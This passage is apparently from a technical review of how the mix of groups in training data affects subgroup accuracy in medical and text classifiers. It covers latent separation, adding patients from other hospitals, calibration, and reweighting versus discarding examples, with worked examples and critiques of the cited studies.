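| MIMIC-CXR, view | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| MIMIC-CXR, procedure | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| HAM10000, sex | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| HAM10000, source | 0.020 | 0.129 |
| Civil Comments, gender | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| Civil Comments, sexual orientation | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Random groups | −0.001 to 0.001 | −0.010 to 0.008 |

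The effect of a group's share on its accuracy varies widely. When the whole network is fine-tuned, it is nearly 13 points more accurate on skin images from a given source if all the fine-tuning images come from that source than if none do. For race and sex in the chest X-rays, the slope is no larger than chance could produce. Slopes for the random groups reach 0.010 in size when the whole network is fine-tuned, although the reported standard deviation over nine runs is only about 0.003, so a slope of 0.01 is weak evidence that a group's share matters.

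The share of each sex in the training data affected accuracy on the skin images but not on the chest X-rays, so an attribute that makes no difference in one dataset may matter in another. Part of the effect in the skin images may come from the labels, because malignant lesions were about twice as common in one sex as in the other, and changing the mix of sexes therefore also changed the mix of diagnoses.

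The small slope for sex in chest X-rays seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues because a share of zero means different things in the two experiments. When Larrazabal and colleagues trained networks only on men, no X-rays of women were used at any stage. Alloula and colleagues first trained their networks on thousands of X-rays of both sexes, and the second stage could only adjust what the networks had learned. When they instead trained networks from scratch on the different mixes, the slopes of the loss were about ten times as steep as with last-layer fine-tuning. Their small slopes are good evidence about fine-tuning a model that has already learned from both groups, but they do not show that a developer could safely leave women out of the training data altogether.

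### Three explanations that work only sometimes

Developers often assume that extra data from a group helps most if the group was rare in the original training data, or if the model does badly on it. A group's balance of labels might also matter, because changing the share of a group with very unequal numbers of positive and negative labels shifts the overall balance. Alloula and colleagues correlated each of these properties with the slope of a group's loss against its share of the training data, which is negative when the loss falls as the share rises.

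| Property of the group | MIMIC-CXR | HAM10000 | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Initial accuracy | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Class imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

They conclude that none of the three properties is reliable, and none does predict the slope in all three datasets. But this conclusion undervalues initial accuracy. Its correlations with the slope in MIMIC-CXR and Civil Comments are positive and statistically significant, which means that groups with lower initial accuracy gained more from a larger share, as developers assume. The correlation is very strong in Civil Comments. The skin image dataset has only ten groups, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Low initial accuracy seems to be a useful but fallible sign that more of a group's data would help.

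Rarity does worse. Some groups that made up less than a fifth of the original data gained nothing from a larger share.

### Distance inside the model

Alloula and colleagues offer latent separation as the alternative. It measures how different two groups' examples with the same label look in the model's internal representation. They take the features just before the last layer and compare, for example, frontal X-rays of patients who have fluid around the lungs with side-on X-rays of patients who also have it. If the two sets of features have the same distribution, the last layer cannot distinguish the two kinds of image, and training it on either kind should have the same effect. If the features lie in different regions, training the last layer may require examples of both.

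Their main measure is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions over a list of bins,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_b |P(b)-Q(b)| .$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Two bell curves with variance 1 have a distance of 0.20 if their means are 0.5 apart, 0.38 if they are 1 apart and 0.87 if they are 3 apart.

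With the coloured digits, the expected result is clear in advance. Colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is even, but a network needs to recognise a 7 to know that it is odd. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17. The distance between red and green digits was about half that, close to the distance between random groups. Accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply as their share of the fine-tuning data shrank, while accuracy on red or green digits barely changed, even when one colour was absent. Rarity, initial accuracy and class imbalance could not have predicted this difference, because the groups were equal in all three.

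### Why close groups move together

A theorem supports one direction of the argument. Take two last layers fitted on top of the same features, perhaps with different shares of a group, and test both on the same population. Suppose that for each label the total variation distance between the two groups' features is at most $\varepsilon$. Then each group's balanced accuracy satisfies

$$\big|\mathrm{Acc}'_g-\mathrm{Acc}''_g\big|\ \le\ 2\varepsilon+\big|\mathrm{Acc}'-\mathrm{Acc}''\big| ,$$

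where the primes mark the two models and accuracies without a subscript refer to everyone. If $\varepsilon=0.05$ and overall accuracy changes by 0.01, no group's accuracy can change by more than 0.11.

The proof first considers people with the same label. A model is right about them whenever their features fall in a certain region. The distribution of their features is a mixture of the two groups' distributions. If a group makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the mixture, its distance from the mixture is $1-\pi$ times its distance from the other group, and so at most $\varepsilon$. The probability of landing in the region therefore differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the group and everyone with that label. Averaging over the two labels puts each model's accuracy on the group within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy. The bound follows from adding three differences, which are the first model's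 group accuracy versus its overall accuracy, the first model's overall accuracy versus the second's, and the second model's overall accuracy versus its group accuracy.

Keeping the factor $1-\pi$ makes the bound tighter. If a minority makes up 10% of the test examples with each label and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first term is 0.18 for the minority and 0.02 for the majority. The majority's accuracy must stay close to the overall figure, so the bound allows the minority's accuracy to change much more.

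The proof does not depend on how the two models were trained, so the same bound would hold for last layers that differ only in their random starting weights. The bound means that groups with similar features gain and lose accuracy together. The link to a group's share comes from a separate observation that overall accuracy hardly changed with the mix of groups, with a standard deviation of at most 0.002 in the three real datasets.

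The bound is also loose. Most of its values for the chest X-rays and online comments lay between 0 and 0.25, whereas the largest accuracy slope under last-layer fine-tuning was 0.02. For the skin images, the bound exceeded 0.5. Because it is an upper bound, it cannot show that distant groups must benefit from a larger share. Suppose two groups' features lie far apart in a direction unrelated to the label. Their distance is close to 1, yet a last layer that gives that direction no weight works equally well for both. The X-ray views come close to this case. Their features are far apart, but the accuracy slope for view was only 0.001 when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer.

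### Correlation and intervention

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether greater distance goes with greater sensitivity. In all three real datasets, attributes with more separated groups had significantly steeper loss slopes. The correlation persisted when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, trained from scratch or used fewer examples. Groups defined by how an image was made were generally farther apart than groups defined by characteristics of the people in it. The evidence is weakest for the skin images, which supply only five data points, one of them from a random split.

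To test whether the distance between groups affects how much accuracy changes with a group's share, they reduced the distance directly. During a network's initial training on chest X-rays, they added a penalty on the gap between the groups' mean features for each label. For five attributes with large distances, the average distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average change in accuracy as the share changed fell from 0.010 to zero.

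This supports the hypothesis, but the penalty also cut the network's overall accuracy from 79.4% to 73.7%. A network that extracts less information from an image may respond less to any change in its training data. A fairer comparison would use a network that was equally inaccurate for some other reason. The theorem doesn't explain the result, since a distance of 0.87 still allows accuracy to change by any amount.

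### Choosing what to balance in a radiology model

The most practical test used two foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which are large networks each trained on more than a million images. Alloula and colleagues ran chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR through each model, measured how far apart the groups were in the resulting features, and trained a single new layer on 16,000 examples. The distances were largest for the imaging attributes, followed by age, sex and ethnicity. If the hypothesis is right, a developer with a limited budget should first balance the training data by view and scanning procedure.

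The results matched the prediction. Splitting the training data evenly by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by more than 0.02 with CheXagent and more than 0.03 with RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, compared with using data from one group alone. Balancing by sex or race had little effect. Across attributes, the correlation between distance and sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.95. It was 0.78 in a further test in which a small set of extra weights inside CheXagent was adjusted along with the new layer.

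The comparison is between a group making up half of the data and none of it. If each group's accuracy rose in a straight line with its share of the data, at the same rate for both groups, one group's gain would cancel the other's loss and the average would be the same at every mix. The gain from an even split must therefore come mainly from a group's first examples raising its accuracy more than later ones do. In the smaller networks, the slopes were about twice as steep near the ends of the range as over the whole range. A hospital that already has 20% side-on X-rays would probably gain much less than two or three points by going to 50%.

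### Means, covariances and the direction of the effect

Latent separation connects these experiments to the earlier theory, in which groups differed in mean and covariance. Besides total variation, Alloula and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance, which treats each group's features as a Gaussian cloud:

$$\mathrm{FD}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

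The first term is the squared distance between the group means, and the second measures the difference in spread. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the features are Gaussian, these means and covariances also determine the total variation distance.

But the Fréchet distance combines differences in mean and differences in spread, which have different effects in the least-squares model. Two groups with equal spreads and means 3 apart have a distance of 9. Two groups with the same mean and ten uncorrelated features, each with variance 1 in one group and 4 in the other, have a distance of 10. In the model, groups with different means each gain from a larger share of their own data, at least until that share is well above half. When the spreads differ instead, only the group with the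 larger spread gains.

The distance between two groups is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which group would lose accuracy. Averaging the two groups' slopes hides this too. For kidneys in TotalSegmentator, scans from their own sex raised men's Dice scores by about 0.06 and lowered women's by about 0.03, so the average is a small gain that matches neither sex's result.

A difference in the groups' prediction rules also creates distance between them. If people with the same label have the same distribution of features in both groups, and each label is as common in one group as in the other, then by Bayes' rule the groups share one rule for predicting the label from the features. So if the distance is small, the groups don't differ in mean, covariance or rule, except through differences in how common the labels are. A large distance doesn't show which of these differences is present,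 so a developer still has to try a few mixes of the groups and look at each group separately.

### Measuring the distance

The distances are uncertain. To estimate total variation, Alloula and colleagues reduce the features to fewer dimensions, sort the values along each dimension into 50 bins, compare the groups' histograms and average the results. With few examples, the histograms of identical groups differ by chance. The skin-image test set has 1,000 images, 175 of them malignant. Under a normal approximation, two random halves of the set would have an estimated distance of roughly 0.3, which is consistent with the finding that even random groups exceeded 0.25.

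This problem is worst for small groups. Only 3% of the online comments mention sexual orientation. If the test set has the same proportions as the full data, chance alone would give that attribute a distance of about 0.2, compared with about 0.1 for an even random split. Sexual orientation also had the steepest slopes of any attribute in the comments, so part of the correlation there could reflect group size. Estimating the distance from the same number of examples for every attribute would remove this problem.

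Averaging over dimensions causes an error in the opposite direction because it underestimates the distance. Suppose two groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 100 independent features. The distance on each feature, and therefore the average, is 0.12, but the distance between the full distributions is 0.87. The theorem requires the full distance, so using the average in the formula doesn't give a guaranteed limit. The averages are more useful for ranking attributes within one dataset, which is how the foundation-model experiment used them.

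The ranking also depends on how researchers define the groups. In an earlier paper, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Alloula, Jones and two colleagues pointed out that medical studies often divide patients into white and non-white, or into a few broad age bands, because those are the labels available. They added that such groups can miss the real cause of poor performance. In MIMIC-CXR, "non-white" covers about a third of the examples. If a larger share helped some people in that category and harmed others, the slope for the whole category could still be zero. Alloula and colleagues accept this limit on their result and do not conclude that ethnicity is irrelevant to the choice of training data.

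They also advise against using their method to set exact targets, such as 40% women, because confounding and noise would make such figures unreliable. Since every example they added displaced another, their slopes measure the value of one group's examples relative to the other group's. Even if a slope is zero, both groups might gain a great deal from a larger dataset.

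## Adding intensive-care patients from other hospitals

A hospital that wants more minority patients in its training data, without dropping anyone else, often has to get them from another hospital. If the same rule relates every patient's data to their outcome, and the labels are equally noisy, adding these patients can't make least-squares predictions less precise. But patients at the other hospital may be sicker, its staff may record data differently, and its death rate may be higher or lower.

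Hospital 199 in eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays in the United States, has 42 Black patients out of 2,529. Hospital 443 could supply many more, with 1,352 out of 2,580, but its patients are less like those at hospital 199 than most other hospitals' are. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) scored pairs of eICU hospitals by how easily a simple classifier could tell their patients apart, and hospital 443 was among the three least similar to hospital 199.

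### Whole hospitals and single groups

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, published in April 2026, Tan, Shen and Chen tested whether adding patients from other hospitals improves predictions for particular ethnic groups. They used the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each. For each hospital, they trained a model to predict death using 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added to the training data either 1,000 patients from another hospital or only that hospital's patients from one ethnic group. The models were logistic regression, boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees) and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences of measurements).

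At hospital 167, overall AUC rose whichever hospital supplied the extra patients, but AUC for Black patients fell every time. At hospitals 199 and 338, outside data made the LSTM's predictions for Black patients much more accurate, while its overall accuracy barely changed or fell. At hospital 443, the LSTM improved for patients recorded as "Other" and stayed the same or got worse for everyone else.

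Tan and colleagues repeated the test on MIMIC-IV, a set of records from one Boston hospital, and treated elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three sources. The table shows the change in accuracy for urgent patients, in percentage points.

| Patients added | All | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elective | +0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
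| Emergency | +0.5 | −4.2 | −1.8 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| More urgent | +0.2 | −1.2 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The paper's table of these results has different column headings, which seem to have slipped by one place. Under its headings, the average change across groups in the emergency row, weighted by group size, would be about +1.0, but the overall change would be −0.1. Under the headings above, which match another table in the paper, the weighted average is +0.5, the same as the overall change. The paper's text follows the misplaced headings. It reports that adding elective patients led to losses of 0.1 points for Black patients and 1.1 points for Hispanic patients, but those losses were for Asian and Black patients, respectively.

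### Three unreliable guides

In eICU, a developer choosing which hospital's data to add could not reliably predict how a group's results would change from how much the hospital increased the group's share, how many members of the group it supplied, or how similar its patients were. The LSTM was a partial exception, since all three measures were significantly related to the change in accuracy for Black patients, but not consistently for other groups.

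In MIMIC-IV, the correlation between the change in a group's share and the change in its accuracy ranged from −0.62 for "Other" patients to 0.58 for white patients. Neither is statistically significant. Each correlation is based on only nine combinations of sources, so its absolute value would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. A moderate relationship is therefore still possible. The paper also reports correlations between accuracy changes and the number of group members added, supposedly from experiments that added patients from only one group. But all 45 accuracy changes are identical to those from adding whole sources, so at least one of the two sets must be wrong.

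Similarity had looked more promising in the earlier study, where Shen and colleagues trained a model at one hospital and tested it at another. AUC tended to be lower when the hospitals were less alike. The correlation between dissimilarity and AUC was −0.30, so dissimilarity accounted for about 9% of the variation in AUC. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the overall AUC at hospital 199 from 0.842 to 0.855, but accuracy for its worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, doing the same raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 58% to 83%.

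Like latent separation, the similarity score shows how distinguishable two sets of patients are but not whether the difference will help or hurt.

### Predicting too many deaths, or too few

Tan and colleagues propose a different guide, which they call mean discrepancy. For a group of $N$ test patients, with $y_i=1$ for a death and $\hat y_i=1$ if the model's score reaches the threshold for predicting one, it is

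$$\mathrm{Disc}=\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat y_i-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\right| .$$

The mean discrepancy is the gap between the average predicted label and the average true label. If a model predicts death for 12% of a group and 8% die, the mean discrepancy is 0.04. It is unrelated to the offset of a group's mean, which concerns inputs.

A hospital with a different death rate can create such a gap even if its records are perfectly good. Suppose 8% of patients die at the home hospital, which adds 1,000 patients from a hospital where 1.9% die. (That is the rate at eICU hospital 73, compared with 5 to 10% at the others.) The pooled data have 99 deaths among 2,000 patients, or 4.95%. Suppose also that patients who die have the same distribution of measurements at both hospitals, that survivors do too, and that the model can't tell the hospitals apart. A well-fitted model then multiplies every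 patient's odds of death by

$$\frac{0.0495/0.9505}{0.08/0.92}\approx 0.60 .$$

Suppose that of 100 minority patients at the home hospital, ten have a 60% risk of death and 90 have a risk of about 2.2%. We then expect eight deaths, six of them among the ten sickest. The model predicts death when the risk is at least 50%.

| | Home data only | After the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assigned to the ten sickest | 60% | 47% |
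| Patients predicted to die | 10 | 0 |
| Deaths correctly predicted | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 92% |

The model still ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUC is unchanged, but all the sickest patients now fall below the threshold. The result would be the same if every added patient belonged to the minority. The group's predictions would get worse even though its count and share had both risen.

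Tan and colleagues found that additions which reduced a group's mean discrepancy tended to raise its accuracy, and this held for every ethnic group. Part of that relationship is arithmetic. If a model makes $F$ false alarms and misses $M$ deaths, its mean discrepancy is $|F-M|/N$ and its error rate is $(F+M)/N$. It follows that

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\mathrm{Disc}-\frac{2\min(F,M)}{N}.$$

Accuracy cannot exceed one minus the mean discrepancy, a bound that Tan and colleagues also derive. If the smaller kind of error stays constant, any fall in mean discrepancy raises accuracy by the same amount. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than a correlation between two independent measurements would be.

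A low mean discrepancy doesn't guarantee good predictions either. If ten of 100 patients die and the model instead predicts death for ten survivors, the mean discrepancy is zero and accuracy is 80%. A model that predicts no deaths has a mean discrepancy of 0.10 but an accuracy of 90%.

Tan and colleagues' rule is to pick the source that most reduces the group's mean discrepancy, but this requires training a model with each candidate source and testing it on labelled patients from the group. A hospital that can do this could measure accuracy directly. Mean discrepancy seems more useful for diagnosing a model's errors, because its sign shows whether the model predicts too many deaths or too few, and a hospital may be able to fix that without more data.

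### Calibration instead of more patients

Calibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities so that, for example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% die. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases to convert scores to probabilities. The next table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the added hospital was the best, median or worst choice for each group.

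| Added hospital | Calibration | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

They conclude that combining data selection with calibration gives the highest best-case results and better worst-case ones. The best-case claim mostly holds, since calibration raises the best-case average over the three groups from 4.2 to 5.0 points. But the worst case improves only for white patients. It gets worse for the other two groups, and the worst-case average over all three falls from −3.6 to −5.9.

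This may be because they fitted the calibration on 200 patients drawn from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data. In the worked example, calibrating on such a sample would change nothing, because 47% of the pooled patients with a predicted risk of 47% do die, and the predictions are wrong only for the home hospital. A sample of 200 pooled patients would also contain only about ten deaths, few of them in a minority group.

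Tan and colleagues also argue that choosing a good source matters more than calibration. But they compare the best source without calibration to the worst source with it, which favours their conclusion. With the median source, calibration helped Black and white patients slightly and "Other" patients not at all. Most of these differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty of up to 3.2 points.

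If the only problem is a different death rate, a hospital can correct for it directly. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, did this for models that predict antibiotic resistance at four American medical centres. They shift each prediction from the rate in the training data, $\pi_{\text{train}}$, to the local rate, $\pi_{\text{local}}$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{local}})=\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{model}})-\operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{train}})+\operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{local}}),$$

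where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the worked example this takes the ten sickest patients from 47% back to 60%. It relies on the same assumption as the example, that patients with a given outcome look alike everywhere.

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained on three centres, tested on the fourth and measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The correction reduced this gap in 15 of 20 comparisons, from 0.044 to 0.033 on average. In the five comparisons where the local rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points, the gap fell from 0.061 to 0.037. These results are somewhat optimistic because the correction used the test centre's actual rate, which a hospital would have to estimate from past records.

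That estimate is hard to make for a small group. If hospital 199 used all 42 of its Black patients to estimate a death rate of 8%, the standard error would be about four percentage points. Using the whole hospital's rate avoids this problem but leaves any difference between the groups uncorrected.

Calibration also can't make a model better at ranking patients within a group. On MIMIC-IV, *A Controlled Study of Fairness Interventions for Temporal Graph Transformers* found that calibration alone left the gaps in AUC between groups largely unchanged or made them worse. Applying a separate threshold to each group's calibrated probabilities cut the gap in the proportion of deaths detected from 0.20–0.23 to below 0.03. Separate thresholds require a group label for each new patient, and they change who gets flagged without adding information about who is at risk.

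### When the model recognises the hospital

The worked example assumed that the model couldn't tell the hospitals apart. With images it often can, and this causes a different problem. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (*When More is Less*, 2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from one hospital or from two. They divided the test patients into four groups by hospital and whether they had the disease. In 43% of 108 settings, adding the second hospital lowered accuracy for the worst-served group, even though the test included patients from that hospital. When they kept the total number of training images fixed, the figure rose to 51%.

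They attribute the harm to a shortcut. In their data, 6.8% of the images from one collection showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3% from another. A network that recognises the second collection can predict "no pneumonia" more often for its images, which is usually right but can miss the disease in patients who have it. In 37 of the 47 settings where the worst-served group lost accuracy, accuracy rose for patients whom such a shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. Removing healthy patients until both hospitals had the same disease rate gave better results than the unbalanced mixture in 45 of those 47 settings, but only 33 of the balanced mixtures also beat training on one hospital.

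Adding only patients who have the disease makes the shortcut even stronger. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with breast-screening images from Newfoundland and Labrador, where about 1.3% of the cases were suspicious. They then added only abnormal images from two outside collections. AUC on the local test set fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. A classifier trained on the model's internal features could identify an image's source almost perfectly.

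Every outside image was abnormal, so any feature that marked an image as coming from another hospital also predicted abnormality during training. Such features were useless on the test set, which contained only local images. The training method probably also hurt performance. Each batch contained exactly 20 abnormal images, so the outside images partly replaced local ones in training, even though none were removed from the dataset.

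Outside data can still help. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* reports that models trained on several cohorts did significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one. Variety that helps a model meant for many places may make a model meant for one hospital less accurate. The amount of local data matters too. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) combined between 250 and 16,000 intensive-care patients from Dresden with all of MIMIC-IV. They found that outside data helped when there were few or no local patients, but locally trained models generally did better once there were enough. Simpler models needed fewer local patients to reach that point. The comparison covers all patients together, and a hospital with many patients overall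 may still have very few from a minority group.

### Seven patients in a test set

The eICU results for minority groups often depend on very few people. If a test set of 400 has the same proportions as the hospital, it contains about 29 Black patients at hospital 167 and seven at hospital 199. Changing one prediction then changes the group's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points at hospital 167 and 14 at hospital 199. AUC is even less stable because it depends on the number of deaths. If two of the 29 patients die, the ranking of each accounts for half of the group's AUC. The consistent fall in AUC for Black patients at hospital 167 is therefore less persuasive than it looks, since every comparison may depend on the same few deaths. In a group of four, one extra mistake lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the fall of that size at hospital 199.

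Fairness audits have the same problem. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, a test detected a true gap of 0.05 only 9% of the time with 500 patients per group, and 73% of the time with 8,000. The median group in the accompanying benchmark had 308 patients. Comparing two models on the same patients is more sensitive than comparing two groups, but a comparison based on seven people is still unlikely to be reliable.

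The large number of comparisons also makes false positives likely. Each of the 12 hospitals can add data from any of the other 11, which makes 132 pairs. With three ethnic groups and three models, that gives 1,188 changes in accuracy. If none of the additions had any real effect, a test at the 5% significance level would still flag about 59 of these changes as significant.

Choosing the best and worst sources after seeing the results also exaggerates the differences between them. If all 11 sources had no effect and random error in the measured changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the best source would still appear to add about 4.1 points on average, and the worst to subtract as much. The figures for Black patients without calibration were +4.2 and −4.1. The table therefore can't show how much a hospital would gain by choosing well, though some of the differences between sources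 may be real. To measure that gain, a hospital would have to choose the source using one set of patients and test it on another, and hospital 199 has only 42 Black patients to divide among training, choosing the source and testing it.

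## Reweighting, duplicating and discarding examples

A hospital that can't find more suitable patients can still change how much its existing records count in training. Suppose it has 900 majority and 100 minority records and wants both groups to have equal influence. It could copy the minority records, give them more weight in the loss, discard majority records or generate synthetic minority ones. The table compares these options with collecting 800 new minority patients. Each record has one measurement, which has mean zero in both groups and variance 1 in the majority and 4 in the minority.

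| Method | Rows in training | Distinct real records | Minority's influence on the loss | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 900 + 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.3 |
| Nine copies of each minority record | 900 + 900 | 1,000 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Weight of 9 on each minority record | 900 + 100 | 1,000 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Discard 800 majority records | 100 + 100 | 200 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Add 800 synthetic minority records | 900 + 900 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.9 |
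| Add 800 new minority patients | 900 + 900 | 1,800 | 50% | 2.5 |

Copying and weighting are equivalent if training minimises the average loss over all rows, because nine copies of a record add nine times its loss. Neither adds new patients. The pooled variance rises as it would with 900 real minority patients, but the minority group still has only 100 distinct data points, and any oddity among them now counts nine times. Copying records before splitting them into training and test sets can also put the same patient in both, which makes the test results look too good.

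In the synthetic row, each new record is assumed to lie at a random point on the line between two randomly chosen minority records. Such points have only two thirds of the group's variance, so the pooled variance reaches 1.9 instead of 2.5. SMOTE, a widely used method, places new records between near neighbours instead, so it reduces the group's variance less. A generator that produces too many typical patients, or that was trained on another hospital's data, could also move the group's mean. Adding noise to copies, as in the experiments with celebrity photographs, increases the group's variance, but the copies keep their original labels, which may no longer fit.

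### The cost of unequal weights

Unequal weights make estimates less precise, because a few records then determine much of the result. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. If each record carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the same as a plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ records. With 900 weights of 1 and 100 weights of 9, the sum is 1,800 and the sum of squares is 9,000, so $n_{\text{eff}}=360$.

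| Weight on each minority record | Minority's influence | Effective sample size | Records left if discarding gives the same influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 25% | 800 | 400 |
| 9 | 50% | 360 | 200 |

Moderate weights are cheap and extreme ones are expensive. Discarding costs more than weighting at every level of influence.

In least squares, rebalancing does not help if the groups share a rule, the model can express it and the labels are equally noisy. The Gauss–Markov theorem implies that no set of weights then gives more precise predictions than equal weights. In the earlier example of a wide minority, each of the ten measurements has variance 4 in the minority and 1 in the majority, and the noise variance is 1. The minority's excess risk is 0.031 with the original 1,000 records. It rises to 0.066 when minority records are given a weight of 9 and to 0.080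 when 800 majority records are discarded, but falls to 0.009 when 800 new minority patients are added.

The conclusion reverses when the groups follow different rules. In the earlier example with true slopes of 2 and 1, giving the groups equal influence reduces the minority's error from using the wrong slope by 0.56, but increases the majority's error. With noise variance 1, label noise adds about 0.003 to the risk with weighting and 0.005 with discarding, up from 0.001 before, so the increase hardly matters by comparison.

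### When weights stop working

Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly. Once the loss on each example is zero, weighting some examples nine times as heavily changes nothing. A similar problem affects logistic regression when a boundary separates the two labels completely. Without a penalty on large coefficients, training then moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest to it. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that reweighting leaves that boundary where it is, but discarding examples can move it by removing some of the nearest ones.

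They compared the methods on four standard datasets: CelebA, Civil Comments, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. In Waterbirds, a network distinguishes land birds from water birds in pictures whose background usually matches the bird. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" often appear when the answer is contradiction. A group is a combination of a label and an attribute, such as blond men, who account for 1,387 of the 162,770 CelebA photographs. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on the group with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs.

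| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Reweight to equal labels | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Discard to equal labels | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Reweight to equal groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discard to equal groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

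(Group DRO is a method that minimises the worst group's loss, and a later subsection explains it.)

Discarding examples until the groups are the same size leaves only 3.4% of the CelebA photographs and 4.7% of the Waterbirds pictures, yet the worst group's score rises by about six points on CelebA and four on Waterbirds. Discarding without regard to groups is risky. On Civil Comments, discarding examples to equalise only the labels lowered the worst group's score by ten points, perhaps because it removed many of that group's few examples.

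Reweighting was more sensitive to training settings than discarding. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues turned off early stopping and used only a weak penalty on large weights, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and by 1.5 with discarding. They suggest that stopping early makes reweighting resemble discarding, because the network has then been trained on only some of the majority examples. They estimate that three passes cover 44% of the majority photographs in CelebA. If each pass draws as many photographs as the dataset holds, one pass would cover 44% and three would cover about 83%. The resemblance is therefore probably weaker than they suggest.

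These results are good evidence for breaking a misleading link between an attribute and a label, but weaker evidence for raising a demographic group's share. Men already make up 42% of the CelebA photographs, and the problem is that few of them are blond. The networks tested, ResNet-50 and BERT, are small by current standards.

One explanation of why discarding can help is that the most extreme example in a larger group tends to lie further out. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding lowers the worst group's error for support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest margin, when inputs have heavy tails. Suppose one label has 900 examples and the other has 100, and the distance each example strays towards the other label follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The most extreme example strays about 7.4 units on average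 for the larger label and 5.2 for the smaller. A boundary midway between these two examples lies about 1.1 units too close to the smaller label. Randomly discarding 800 of the larger label's examples would put the boundary in the right place on average.

### Large models and different rules

*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) works out when discarding examples helps in a simplified neural network. The network's hidden layer has random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. Both groups have the same distribution of inputs, but each follows its own linear rule. The network therefore can't tell from an input which group's rule to apply, which makes this the hardest case for the minority.

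Discarding helps most when the rules differ greatly and the imbalance is severe. If the rules are close and the network is very large, it makes predictions for the minority slightly worse. With unlimited data and hidden units, the reason is easy to see. The model then learns the average of the two rules, weighted by the groups' shares, and its error on the minority is

$$(1-p)^2\,\|\beta_1-\beta_2\|^2 .$$

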